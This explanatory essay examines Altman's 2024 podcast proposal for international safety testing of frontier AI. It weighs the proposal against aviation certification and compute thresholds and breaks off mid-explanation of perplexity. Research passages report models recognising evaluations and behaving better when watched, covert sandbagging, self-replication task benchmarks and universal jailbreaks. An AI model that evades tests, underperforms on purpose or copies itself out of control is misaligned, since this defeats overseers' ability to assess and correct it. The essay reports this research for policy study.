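# Sam Altman's May 2024 proposal on the All-In podcast for international safety testing of the most powerful AI models

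## What did Altman say on the podcast, and what was he answering?

In May 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the *All-In* podcast that he would like an international agency to make sure the most powerful AI systems go through safety tests. *All-In* is a weekly show about technology, business and politics. Its four hosts, Jason Calacanis, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg, all invest in technology companies. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the time of the interview it was the best-known AI developer in the world. Altman and the hosts discussed regulation for about eight minutes of the interview, which lasted just over an hour. During that discussion he twice compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass tests before they can carry passengers.

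The proposal concerns frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Developers train such a model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on a vast body of examples. The weights determine how the model behaves, but nobody can reliably tell from them what it can do, so finding out whether a model is dangerous mostly requires testing it. Researchers and lawmakers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. A rule that covers only the strongest models needs a threshold, set by cost, training compute or capability, above which it applies.

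### The agency before the podcast

Altman had been arguing for an agency for a year. On 16 May 2023 he testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, where Senator John Kennedy asked him what rules he would write. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, and audits by independent experts.

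Six days later Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short statement called "Governance of superintelligence", which moved the idea to the international level. Their model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that no one diverts material to weapons. Above some threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, an international authority would inspect AI systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers deploy their models. Below it, they wrote, companies and open-source projects should be free to work without licences or audits. So Altman had already proposed an exemption for smaller developers before the podcast hosts pressed him.

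The hosts had heard all this and disliked it. Within days of the Senate hearing, they discussed it in an episode titled *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators*. The title reflects a suspicion of regulatory capture, an old idea in economics, in which regulation is bent to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. A market leader that asks for licences may be motivated by safety or by the knowledge that licences are harder for its competitors to get.

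### The exchange

The interview came out on Friday 10 May 2024. In it, Altman says OpenAI put out "the spec" the day before, meaning the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. OpenAI published it on 8 May, which would put the recording on 9 May. But after Altman leaves the call, the hosts say AlphaFold 3, Google's model of how biological molecules fit together, was announced "today", and Google also announced it on 8 May, so either Altman or the hosts were off by a day. The wording below comes from two machine-made transcripts, which differ in filler words and garbled names but agree on Altman's main sentences.

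About 42 minutes into All-In's *In conversation with Sam Altman*, Palihapitiya asked what people mean when they say "regulate AI", and Friedberg asked for a comment on California's proposed rules. Altman answered the California question first, saying that most of the state proposals he had seen concerned him and that he had "a general fear of the states all doing this" by themselves. He thought people meant incompatible things by regulating AI: some would ban the technology, some would forbid developers to release models openly, and some would require them to do so.

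Then he came to what he was "personally most interested in". At some point in "the not super distant future", he said, frontier systems would be capable of "significant global harm". He might be wrong about that, he added. For such systems he wanted oversight of the kind the world has for nuclear weapons or synthetic biology: "some sort of international agency" that would watch the strongest models and see to it that they went through "reasonable safety testing". The tests should show that a system was not going to escape and "recursively self improve". Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. (His two precedents are quite unequal. Nuclear material has the IAEA's inspectors, while the treaty against biological weapons has no inspectorate at all.)

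Calacanis raised the regulatory capture objection directly, saying that OpenAI had the resources to lobby and "cozy up" to politicians, while the startups that the hosts invest in did not. Altman answered that he would "be fine with" an agency that looked only at models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion, or more than $100 billion "or whatever", and that he did not think such a line put any regulatory burden on startups. The two figures differ by a factor of ten, and he was saying what he could accept rather than proposing a specific threshold. Both figures refer to the cost of the computers, not the training run. His answer did seem to satisfy Calacanis, who compared the idea to nuclear inspection, where inspectors have few people to inspect because few have the raw material for a bomb.

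Before the next question, Altman added, "I'd be super nervous about regulatory overreach here." He said governments could get this wrong by doing way too much, "or even a little too much", or by doing too little. He had seen regulatory overreach and capture turn out very badly in other fields. He acknowledged that "maybe nothing will happen", but thought it was part of OpenAI's duty to talk about what it believed was coming.

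Friedberg's objection, unlike Calacanis's, was that the California bill and some federal ones would let the government audit code, trade secrets and the "parameters and the weightings" of a model, and require the government's "checkmark" before a company could deploy it. He thought lawmakers were writing these bills out of fear and that none of it would make sense within 12 months.

"Totally," said Altman. He said this was why he had pushed for an agency for "the big picture stuff" rather than detailed law. In 12 months "it will all be written wrong", he said, and even "true world experts" could not get it right 12 or 24 months ahead. He included auditing a company's source code and going through its weights one by one in "a lot of crazy proposals out there". He then made the first aircraft comparison, saying that before an airplane gets certified "there's like a set of safety tests", and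 that running those is different from "reading all of your code".

Friedberg, one of the hosts, then said that this means reviewing a model's output and not its insides. One transcript runs the speakers together, which makes the remark look like Altman's, but the other labels the speakers and attributes it to Friedberg. Altman agreed with it, and a few minutes later he asked in his own words for "safety testing on the outputs at an international level". Both men therefore supported output testing, which judges a model by what it does in tests without inspecting its code or weights.

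Palihapitiya began the last part of the discussion by asking whether Meta was solving the problem the right way by releasing its Llama models with few built-in restrictions and a separate filter called Llama Guard. Altman said some things would certainly go wrong with models of current strength, but that he had no "catastrophic risk worries with a GPT-4 level model", GPT-4 being OpenAI's strongest at the time. He suggested they might find "more common ground" if they discussed only models technically capable of recursive self-improvement, or of "autonomously designing and deploying a bioweapon", whether or not anyone meant to use them that way. He said people are happy to have some sort of testing framework where "significant loss of human life is a serious possibility". He again used airplanes as his example, saying "I don't think about an airplane when I get on it" and that he just assumes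 it will be safe.

Altman's first comparison described a method of testing in which the tester examines the finished product rather than the plans, though aviation authorities in fact examine a good deal of both. His second described a result, public trust so complete that passengers forget about the testing. Neither comparison makes clear what would happen to a model that failed. An aircraft design can't go into airline service without a certificate, so the natural reading is that a model would have to pass before release. But that would be the government "checkmark" Friedberg had just complained about, and Altman never said whether his agency would have one. He had spoken plainly in 2023 of granting and revoking licences, but he didn't use the word on the podcast. He may have softened his view, or he may have been putting the same view more gently to four people who disliked it; the eight-minute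 conversation isn't enough to tell which.

Altman also changed his criterion for which models should be tested. He began with capability (systems that could do global harm), switched to the price of the computers when Calacanis raised startups, and returned to capability at the end. A cheap model that could design a bioweapon would be tested under the capability criterion but not under the price criterion.

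Altman said less about smaller models than people sometimes credit him with. He said that a threshold of 10 or 100 billion dollars would not burden startups, and that he had no catastrophic worries about models at the level of GPT-4. He did not say that smaller models should be free of regulation altogether, and he did not tie his warning about overreach to small developers. He objected to statutes because they go out of date, an objection that applies to models of any size.

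### What the California bill required

Friedberg was describing SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February 2024 to place safety duties on developers of very large models. Altman did not dispute Friedberg's account. The bill had attracted little notice at first, but *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts how strong objections then spread across Twitter and Substack within about a week. The hosts' questions came out of that argument.

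Legislators had amended the bill on 30 April, shortly before the recording. On the point in dispute, the 16 April and 5 June versions are the same, in that the developer certifies and the state receives the certificate. The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defines a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one that could be expected to perform as well as such a model would have in 2024. Before training a covered model, the developer may determine that it qualifies for a "limited duty exemption", roughly because the developer can reasonably rule out certain hazardous capabilities. These include helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological or nuclear weapon, or doing at least 500 million dollars of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The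 developer then certifies its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

A developer that cannot claim the exemption must protect the weights against theft, be able to shut the model down, and write a safety protocol that names specific tests, with a copy for the Division. After training, it runs the tests itself. Under the California Legislature's June text, the certificate reporting the methods and results may reach the state as late as 30 days after the model's release, so it cannot serve as the government's consent to that release. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), gives the same deadline.

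Friedberg was wrong about the checkmark. He was also wrong about officials reading the weights, since the bill gave the Division no such task. The Division was to review developers' annual certificates, publish summaries, issue guidance and advise the Attorney General. The supporters' explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, describes the testing as "self-assessments". Mandatory outside audits, starting in 2028, appeared only later, in amendments proposed in a California Assembly committee.

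Friedberg's worry still had some basis. The state would have received detailed accounts of how a company tests its models, which the company might well consider a trade secret. The bill forbade a developer to release a model while an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, and the Attorney General could ask a court to impose fines or, in case of harm or imminent danger, to have a model shut down or deleted. A cautious lawyer might treat that as nearly as binding as an approval rule. He also had federal proposals in mind, and some of those did involve permission. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license developers of advanced models and have the power to audit them. Even MultiState, which tracks state legislation professionally, made the same mistake about California. Its *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*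 says developers would obtain a certification of compliance from the new division.

The bill had much in common with what Altman wanted, though neither side of the conversation brought this out. It would not have covered GPT-4 but would probably have covered GPT-5, according to *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that supported the bill. It judged models by tests for weapons and dangerous autonomous behaviour, and left much of the detail to guidance from an agency. The big differences were that a single state would run it and that its threshold was far lower. The bill was arguably milder about who checks the models, because developers would have assessed their own, whereas Altman wanted an outside body to ensure the testing. OpenAI still came out against the bill that August.

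### How others heard it

Mowshowitz, who had recently written a long defence of the bill, called the hosts' comments on regulation "flat out misinformation and scaremongering" in *AI #64*, his newsletter for that week. He had enjoyed the 45 minutes before them and was disappointed. The text of the bill supports him on the government checkmark and the reading of weights. But "scaremongering" assumes a motive, and Friedberg may simply have believed what he said, given how many people had misread SB 1047 by then.

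He was kinder to Altman, who he thought "handles it well" by steering the talk back to the need to monitor future systems. But he also wrote that Altman "dodges direct comment on current proposals". That seems about half right to me.

Altman said that most of the California proposals concerned him, but he never named SB 1047 or said which of its provisions troubled him. He did not dispute Friedberg's account of the bill.

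Mowshowitz also wrote that the claim about laws being wrong in 12 months might hold for very detailed rules, but it seemed to him a reason to give government a better view of what developers are doing now. He noted, as Altman had not, that a filter like Llama Guard protects people only if it always runs between the model and the user, and that someone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

Most people who heard of the proposal probably saw a much shorter version of it. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says an international agency should monitor the 'most powerful'* (2024) kept the warning about overreach but left out the cost threshold and Altman's concern about the California bills. It also changed his contrast between an agency and rules written into law into one between an international agency and national legislation. It concluded that, "in simple terms", Altman thought AI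 should be regulated like an airplane.

Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says the AI revolution should face regulations* went further, putting "like airlines" in the headline and omitting both the threshold and the overreach warning. Both outlets quoted Altman's remark about boarding a plane without a second thought, but neither quoted his remark that tests are different from reading code. Their readers saw the reassuring comparison without the limit he had used it to set. The word "airlines" makes this worse, because airline regulation also covers crews, maintenance and daily operations, while Altman had spoken only of testing the aircraft.

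## Could AI models be safety-tested the way aircraft are?

AI models could be safety-tested the way aircraft are only in part. Aviation authorities test a new aircraft before they approve it, as Altman said, but the tests confirm an engineering case that the authority has usually been examining for years. Nobody can yet make such a case for an AI model. Testers can still learn a good deal about what a model can do by testing its outputs, and government testers in several countries already do this.

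### How an airliner gets approval

The longest step is type certification, in which an aviation authority confirms that an aircraft design meets its safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does it in the European Union.

According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the manufacturer first briefs the agency on the design and applies for certification. The agency then sets the "certification basis", the rules that the design must meet, and writes special conditions for features the existing rules do not cover. For each rule, the manufacturer proposes how it will show compliance, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA decides whether that method is sound. In the test phase that follows, inspectors check that the prototypes match the design, the manufacturer hands over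 engineering data and safety assessments, and the FAA oversees flight tests. EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes a similar process, which allows five years for a large aircraft, with extensions if necessary.

A type certificate covers only a design, so the manufacturer also needs approval to build copies of it. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the agency audits the company's organisation, factory and quality system. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. The US statute *49 U.S.C. § 44704*, as published by OpenJurist, requires the FAA to find that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is in condition for safe operation. A company with a production certificate can get an airworthiness certificate "without further showing", so the FAA relies heavily on its audit of the company.

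Little of the production stage would carry over to AI, because every copy of a model is the same file, and a computer can confirm that in seconds. Aviation law has a supplemental type certificate for changes to an approved design, but AI developers constantly retrain their models, rewrite their standing instructions and connect them to new tools. A testing regime modeled on aviation would need a rule for how big a change requires retesting.

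### Who would do it internationally?

No international body issues any of these certificates. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for states to apply and audits how states do so. ICAO says its audits cover the laws, resources and other capacities of its 193 member states, but not airlines, airports or other operators. Airliners can be sold across borders largely because national and regional authorities check and accept each other's work. EASA certifies European designs and the FAA validates them, while the FAA certifies American designs and EASA validates them.

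The IAEA, which Altman cited as a model in 2023, sends its own inspectors, but they look for diverted nuclear material. They count the material, seal it, film it and take samples (IAEA, 2015). NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports more than 3,000 field verifications that year at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. These checks don't establish that a reactor is safe to run. The IAEA also publishes safety standards, but national regulators license the reactors.

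On the podcast, Altman therefore combined an international agency like the nuclear field's with safety tests like aviation's. Neither field has an international body that itself tests products for safety. AI might need one anyway, but Altman could not cite either precedent as evidence that it would work.

The nuclear precedent also has two problems. Until the early 1990s, inspectors concentrated on material that states had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear programme. The IAEA responded with an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that accept it. An AI agency that tested only the models developers brought to it would likewise miss any they withheld. The second problem is that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to offer for inspection, and the IAEA inspects a selection of those.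 Two of the five, the United States and China, are also home to the strongest AI developers.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a plan much closer to aviation practice. An International AI Organization would certify states, an approach the paper calls jurisdictional certification, and leave the certification of companies and models to each state's own regulator. To certify a state, the organisation would check that it had adopted the agreed minimum standards and could enforce them.

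The pressure to comply would come from trade. Participating states would refuse goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified state, and could also refuse to sell that state specialised chips. Similarly, the FAA can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. In the stronger version of the plan, a state must write these restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. The penalties would then apply by default unless governments acted together to prevent them.

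One attraction of this design is that a developer would deal with its own country's regulator. Trager and colleagues worry that states might use an international inspectorate to learn a competitor's secrets, as people believe some did with the IAEA. They also concede that software is harder to stop at borders than goods, and that if one key state left the stronger version, others might follow. I think the larger difficulty is that the plan starts from an agreed minimum standard. Aviation built up its standards over decades of accidents and investigations, and AI has nothing comparable yet. The plan also leaves out military AI.

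### Is certification really "different than reading all of your code"?

Altman was right that FAA officials do not read every line of an aircraft's software, but they do not approve the software by test-flying the aircraft either.

Most flight software goes through a process called DO-178C, after the guidance document that describes it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, though not the only one, to show that software complies with the rules. The process starts with an assessment of how bad a failure would be. This determines how many objectives the software must meet, from none if a failure would have no effect on safety to 71 if it could destroy the aircraft. The developer writes down what the software must do, derives more detailed requirements from that, and keeps records that trace each piece of code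 back to a requirement. For the most critical software, someone other than the programmer checks the code against those requirements. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains that verification includes reviews of plans and designs as well as testing. FAA guidance has set out software reviews during development, during verification and before final certification, with a list of the records available at each.

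The developer also measures which parts of the code ran during testing, which Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* calls a key objective. If some code never runs while the developer tests every requirement, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. The standard is stricter for the most critical software. If the program acts only when two conditions both hold, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

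This work on documents and code is necessary because testing cannot establish very low failure rates. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each hour, independently of other hours. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%. Setting e^(−*pn*) = 0.05 gives *pn* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. A thousand hours without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours.

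Aviation needs far better than that. *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production* gives the usual rule for aircraft systems, which is that a catastrophic failure condition must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours and must not result from any single failure. To show one in a billion by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need some 340 years. The authorities rely instead on analysis of the design, backup systems and discipline in how the software gets written. (DO-178C itself assigns no failure probability to software; the process is a substitute for a number that nobody can measure.)

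The Boeing 737 MAX shows what happens when the regulator does not know enough about the design. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and during development Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it more power over the tail. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about MCAS. Bad sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

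Testers needed to know that MCAS relied on a single sensor to have a reason to feed it a false reading, and that knowledge came from the design documents. More flights with working sensors would not have exposed the problem. In 2020 Congress responded with a statute, reproduced by OpenJurist, that requires airliner makers to tell the FAA about any system that changes the flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail, and to report significant later design changes. The FAA still delegates certification work to manufacturers, partly because they have most of the experts. Trager and colleagues note the same difficulty in AI, where most people who could write the standards work for a few companies.

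### What output tests can and can't show about an AI model

The case for output testing is stronger than the comparison with flight software suggests. A model's weights don't reveal what it will do, so an inspector with complete access would still need to run tests. The DO-178C methods don't transfer to AI models because the program that runs a model is fairly short and a single prompt exercises most of it, while the behaviour comes from weights that no one wrote to meet a requirement. Testing outputs takes weeks rather than years, and the same test works on models built in different ways. It also lets companies keep their source code and training methods to themselves, which addresses Friedberg's worry about trade secrets.

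For the dangers Altman named, testers first need to know whether a model has a given ability, and one success can settle that. If a model breaks into a realistic practice network without help, it has the ability, even if testers don't understand its internal workings. Biological tests are less direct, because nobody will let a model help make a real weapon. Instead, testers use expert questions about laboratory work, or compare how novices do on harmless tasks with and without the model.

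Tests of whether a model could escape or improve itself divide the problem into smaller tasks. In *RepliBench* (2025), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute gave models 86 tasks in 20 families, such as renting computers, copying weights out of a system and getting past identity checks. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine. Much stronger models have come out since, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the method gives testers a warning before a model can do all the steps together.

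A failure to find danger is much weaker evidence. The testers may have used poor instructions or given the model too few tools. They also can't try every prompt, so the 3/*n* rule applies to AI too. If 10,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use produce no dangerous answer, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 dangerous answers a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. This bound doesn't hold for attackers, who don't choose their prompts at random. The AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had found a "universal jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets around safeguards across many topics, for every system they had tested. Finding one was getting harder, though, taking about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

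People can also modify a model after the test. This matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then train the model further. Testers can partly address this by making harmful modifications themselves. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The modified model still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "high" level of risk in both areas. This is a good test of what a capable attacker could do at the time, but it doesn't cover training methods invented a year later. By then the developer can't recall the weights, whereas the FAA was able to ground the 737 MAX for 20 months.

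An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, a difficulty with no equivalent in aviation. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

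Apollo Research and OpenAI found in September 2025 that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, which can distort the results. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test, and the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

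The strongest reason to doubt Altman's distinction between testing a model's outputs and looking inside it is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed those patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. That experiment required access to the model's internals, which Trager and colleagues had written in 2023 that some evaluations would need. Such access wouldn't require officials to go through the weights "one by one", which Altman was right to call crazy. Testers could work on the company's premises and take nothing away.

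### The testing that governments do now

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute both test frontier models by agreement with the developers. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits their work on dangerous capabilities and biological safeguards with "concrete improvements" to its systems. For example, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product. Combined with another trick, the flaws let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also gave the UK institute unpublished details of its biological safeguards and versions of the system with protections removed, so the company's practice already goes beyond testing finished outputs.

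Nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members run joint tests to compare their methods, but the network cannot approve or block a model. It is the closest existing body to the agency Altman proposed, but it works more like a scientific collaboration.

In 2026 the United States added a voluntary review before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June, directs officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners", which can happen before public release. A May draft had allowed 90 days. Tech Policy Press'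 *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. But the order states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance, so a developer could still release a model that did badly on the tests.

OpenAI put its Astra model through the voluntary review before releasing it. "But we of course did it," Altman said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. The order's tests concern hacking, while Altman's examples on the podcast were bioweapons and recursive self-improvement.

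The secrecy is the biggest departure from aviation, where a manufacturer and its competitors know which rules a design has to meet long before the first test flight. The administration finalised the details of the review in August, but they were still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. But that doesn't justify hiding the procedure or what counts as a bad result. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that groups on the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

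## Which models would fall above the line, and would smaller developers be spared?

As far as public information shows, no model that existed in May 2024 would have exceeded the cost threshold Altman said he could accept. By late 2026, the largest developers were using computers that cost more than the lower of his two figures. A threshold that high would spare nearly every smaller developer, but it would also miss any dangerous model that was cheap to train.

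### What $10 billion buys

Most laws count the operations in a training run, so comparing them with Altman's computer prices takes a few assumptions. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a research group's page on trends in AI. Suppose a chip costs $50,000 including its share of the servers, networking and building. Then $10 billion buys 200,000 chips. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, performs about 10^15 operations a second at best, and Meta reported getting roughly 40% of that when it trained its largest Llama 3 model. A run of 90 days therefore comes to

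200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 6 × 10^26 operations,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A $100 billion computer would manage ten times as many.

No AI computing site was publicly known to have cost $10 billion by the time of the podcast. In March 2024 Meta described two new clusters of 24,576 H100s each, which would cost about $1.2 billion apiece at the same price. That month The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion supercomputer, so Altman may have based his higher figure on his own company's plans.

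Amazon passed the lower figure with a site in Indiana, which it opened for Anthropic in October 2025 at a reported cost of $11 billion. Others have probably passed it since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. At that rate, OpenAI's planned 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, would cost about $45 billion when complete. A site would need about 2.6 gigawatts to cost $100 billion, and probably none had reached that size by late 2026.

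Setting the threshold by the cost of the computer rather than the cost of the training run creates a problem that Altman did not address. Suppose a startup rents 1,000 chips in the Indiana data centre for a week. Its training run uses only about 2 × 10^23 operations, but the rule could still cover its model because the whole computer cost more than $10 billion. Counting only the chips a developer uses would exempt the startup, but a large developer could then stay below the threshold by training the same model on half as many chips for twice as long.

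### The thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly chosen training compute. On the $10 billion computer in the example, a developer would reach their thresholds quickly.

| Rule | Threshold | Time to reach the compute figure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | About a day and a half |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked in January 2025) | 10^26 operations | About two weeks |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | About two weeks |
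| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | About two weeks |

SB 1047's $100 million is the cost of a training run, while Altman's $10 billion is the cost of a computer, so the hundredfold gap between them overstates the difference. If a $50,000 chip lasts four years, it costs about $1.43 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations takes some 69 million chip-hours, or about $100 million before electricity and staff. On the same basis, a 90-day run would cost about $600 million on Altman's $10 billion computer, or about six times California's figure. At his higher figure of $100 billion, it would be about sixty times.

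The 2023 order also set a threshold for machines, requiring companies to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. That is 100,000 of the chips in the example, or about $5 billion worth. Altman's idea of looking at the computer therefore had a precedent, although the order measured the computer's speed and he measured its price. Chips deliver more speed per dollar each year, so a threshold fixed in dollars would exempt larger and larger training runs.

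### Testing to find out what to test

Altman's second criterion, whether a model can recursively self-improve or make a bioweapon, measures danger directly, which a price threshold cannot do. But applying it requires testing models to decide which ones need testing.

Altman's wording on All-In partly solves this problem. He wanted tests for models with "a reasonable chance of posing a threat", and a regulator can judge that from evidence that is easier to get, such as the size of the training run or the abilities of the previous model. A developer can also test everything important that it builds. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal procedure for severe risks, does not depend on legal compute thresholds. But an international agency could hardly test every model in the world, so it would need some way to choose which ones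 to test.

Helen Toner, who sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, defends compute thresholds as a way to pick out models that need a closer look. In her view, crossing one does not mean a model is dangerous. Training compute is a suitable measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider can check the estimate against the number of chips and how long they ran. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the result is some weeks of unneeded testing.

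The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models because of their capabilities. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) likewise accepts training compute as a workable proxy but wants definitions that change over time and focus on capability.

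The Carnegie Endowment (2025) is more sceptical. It warns that rules tied to a model's characteristics may quickly go out of date, partly because a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. Toner's defence partly answers this, since a regulator can lower a threshold or add other triggers. It is weaker for models that the threshold misses, because nobody examines them more closely.

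### Strong models below the threshold

Such misses have already happened. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says the figure covers all stages of training and calls it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computers. A reply points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most."

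IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models and had already left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

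Altman's price threshold would do better here than the 10^26 rule. If Anthropic trained one of these efficient models at the Indiana site, the model would fall above the $10 billion line even though its training run was small, because Anthropic is rich enough to use a computer that expensive.

A developer with less money would still be exempt. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips. At $50,000 each, they would cost about $100 million, one hundredth of Altman's lower figure. V3 competed with the leading models of a few months earlier, yet its training used about 3 × 10^24 operations, below even the European threshold. This shows that a developer can come close to the frontier with relatively little money, though it doesn't make V3 dangerous.

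Specialised models can be cheaper still. The 2023 order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In the example above, 32 chips costing $1.6 million could perform that many operations in 90 days. Such a model might help design a pathogen even if it couldn't hold a conversation, so a rule about the largest general models would miss it.

Running a model is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years. Earlier estimates varied widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of about threefold on one mathematics test and more than twentyfold on another.

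These are mostly prices for using models, so they do not show that training a dangerous model gets 13 times cheaper each year. But if the computation needed to train a given capability fell only about threefold each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 10^25 in 2026. A fixed threshold would then still cover the newest models, but developers could train models with older dangerous capabilities without reaching it.

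### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that accounts for better training methods. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki, 2026). Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text.

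Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token, the tester takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages them and reverses the sign. If the N correct tokens had probabilities p₁ to p_N,

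log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

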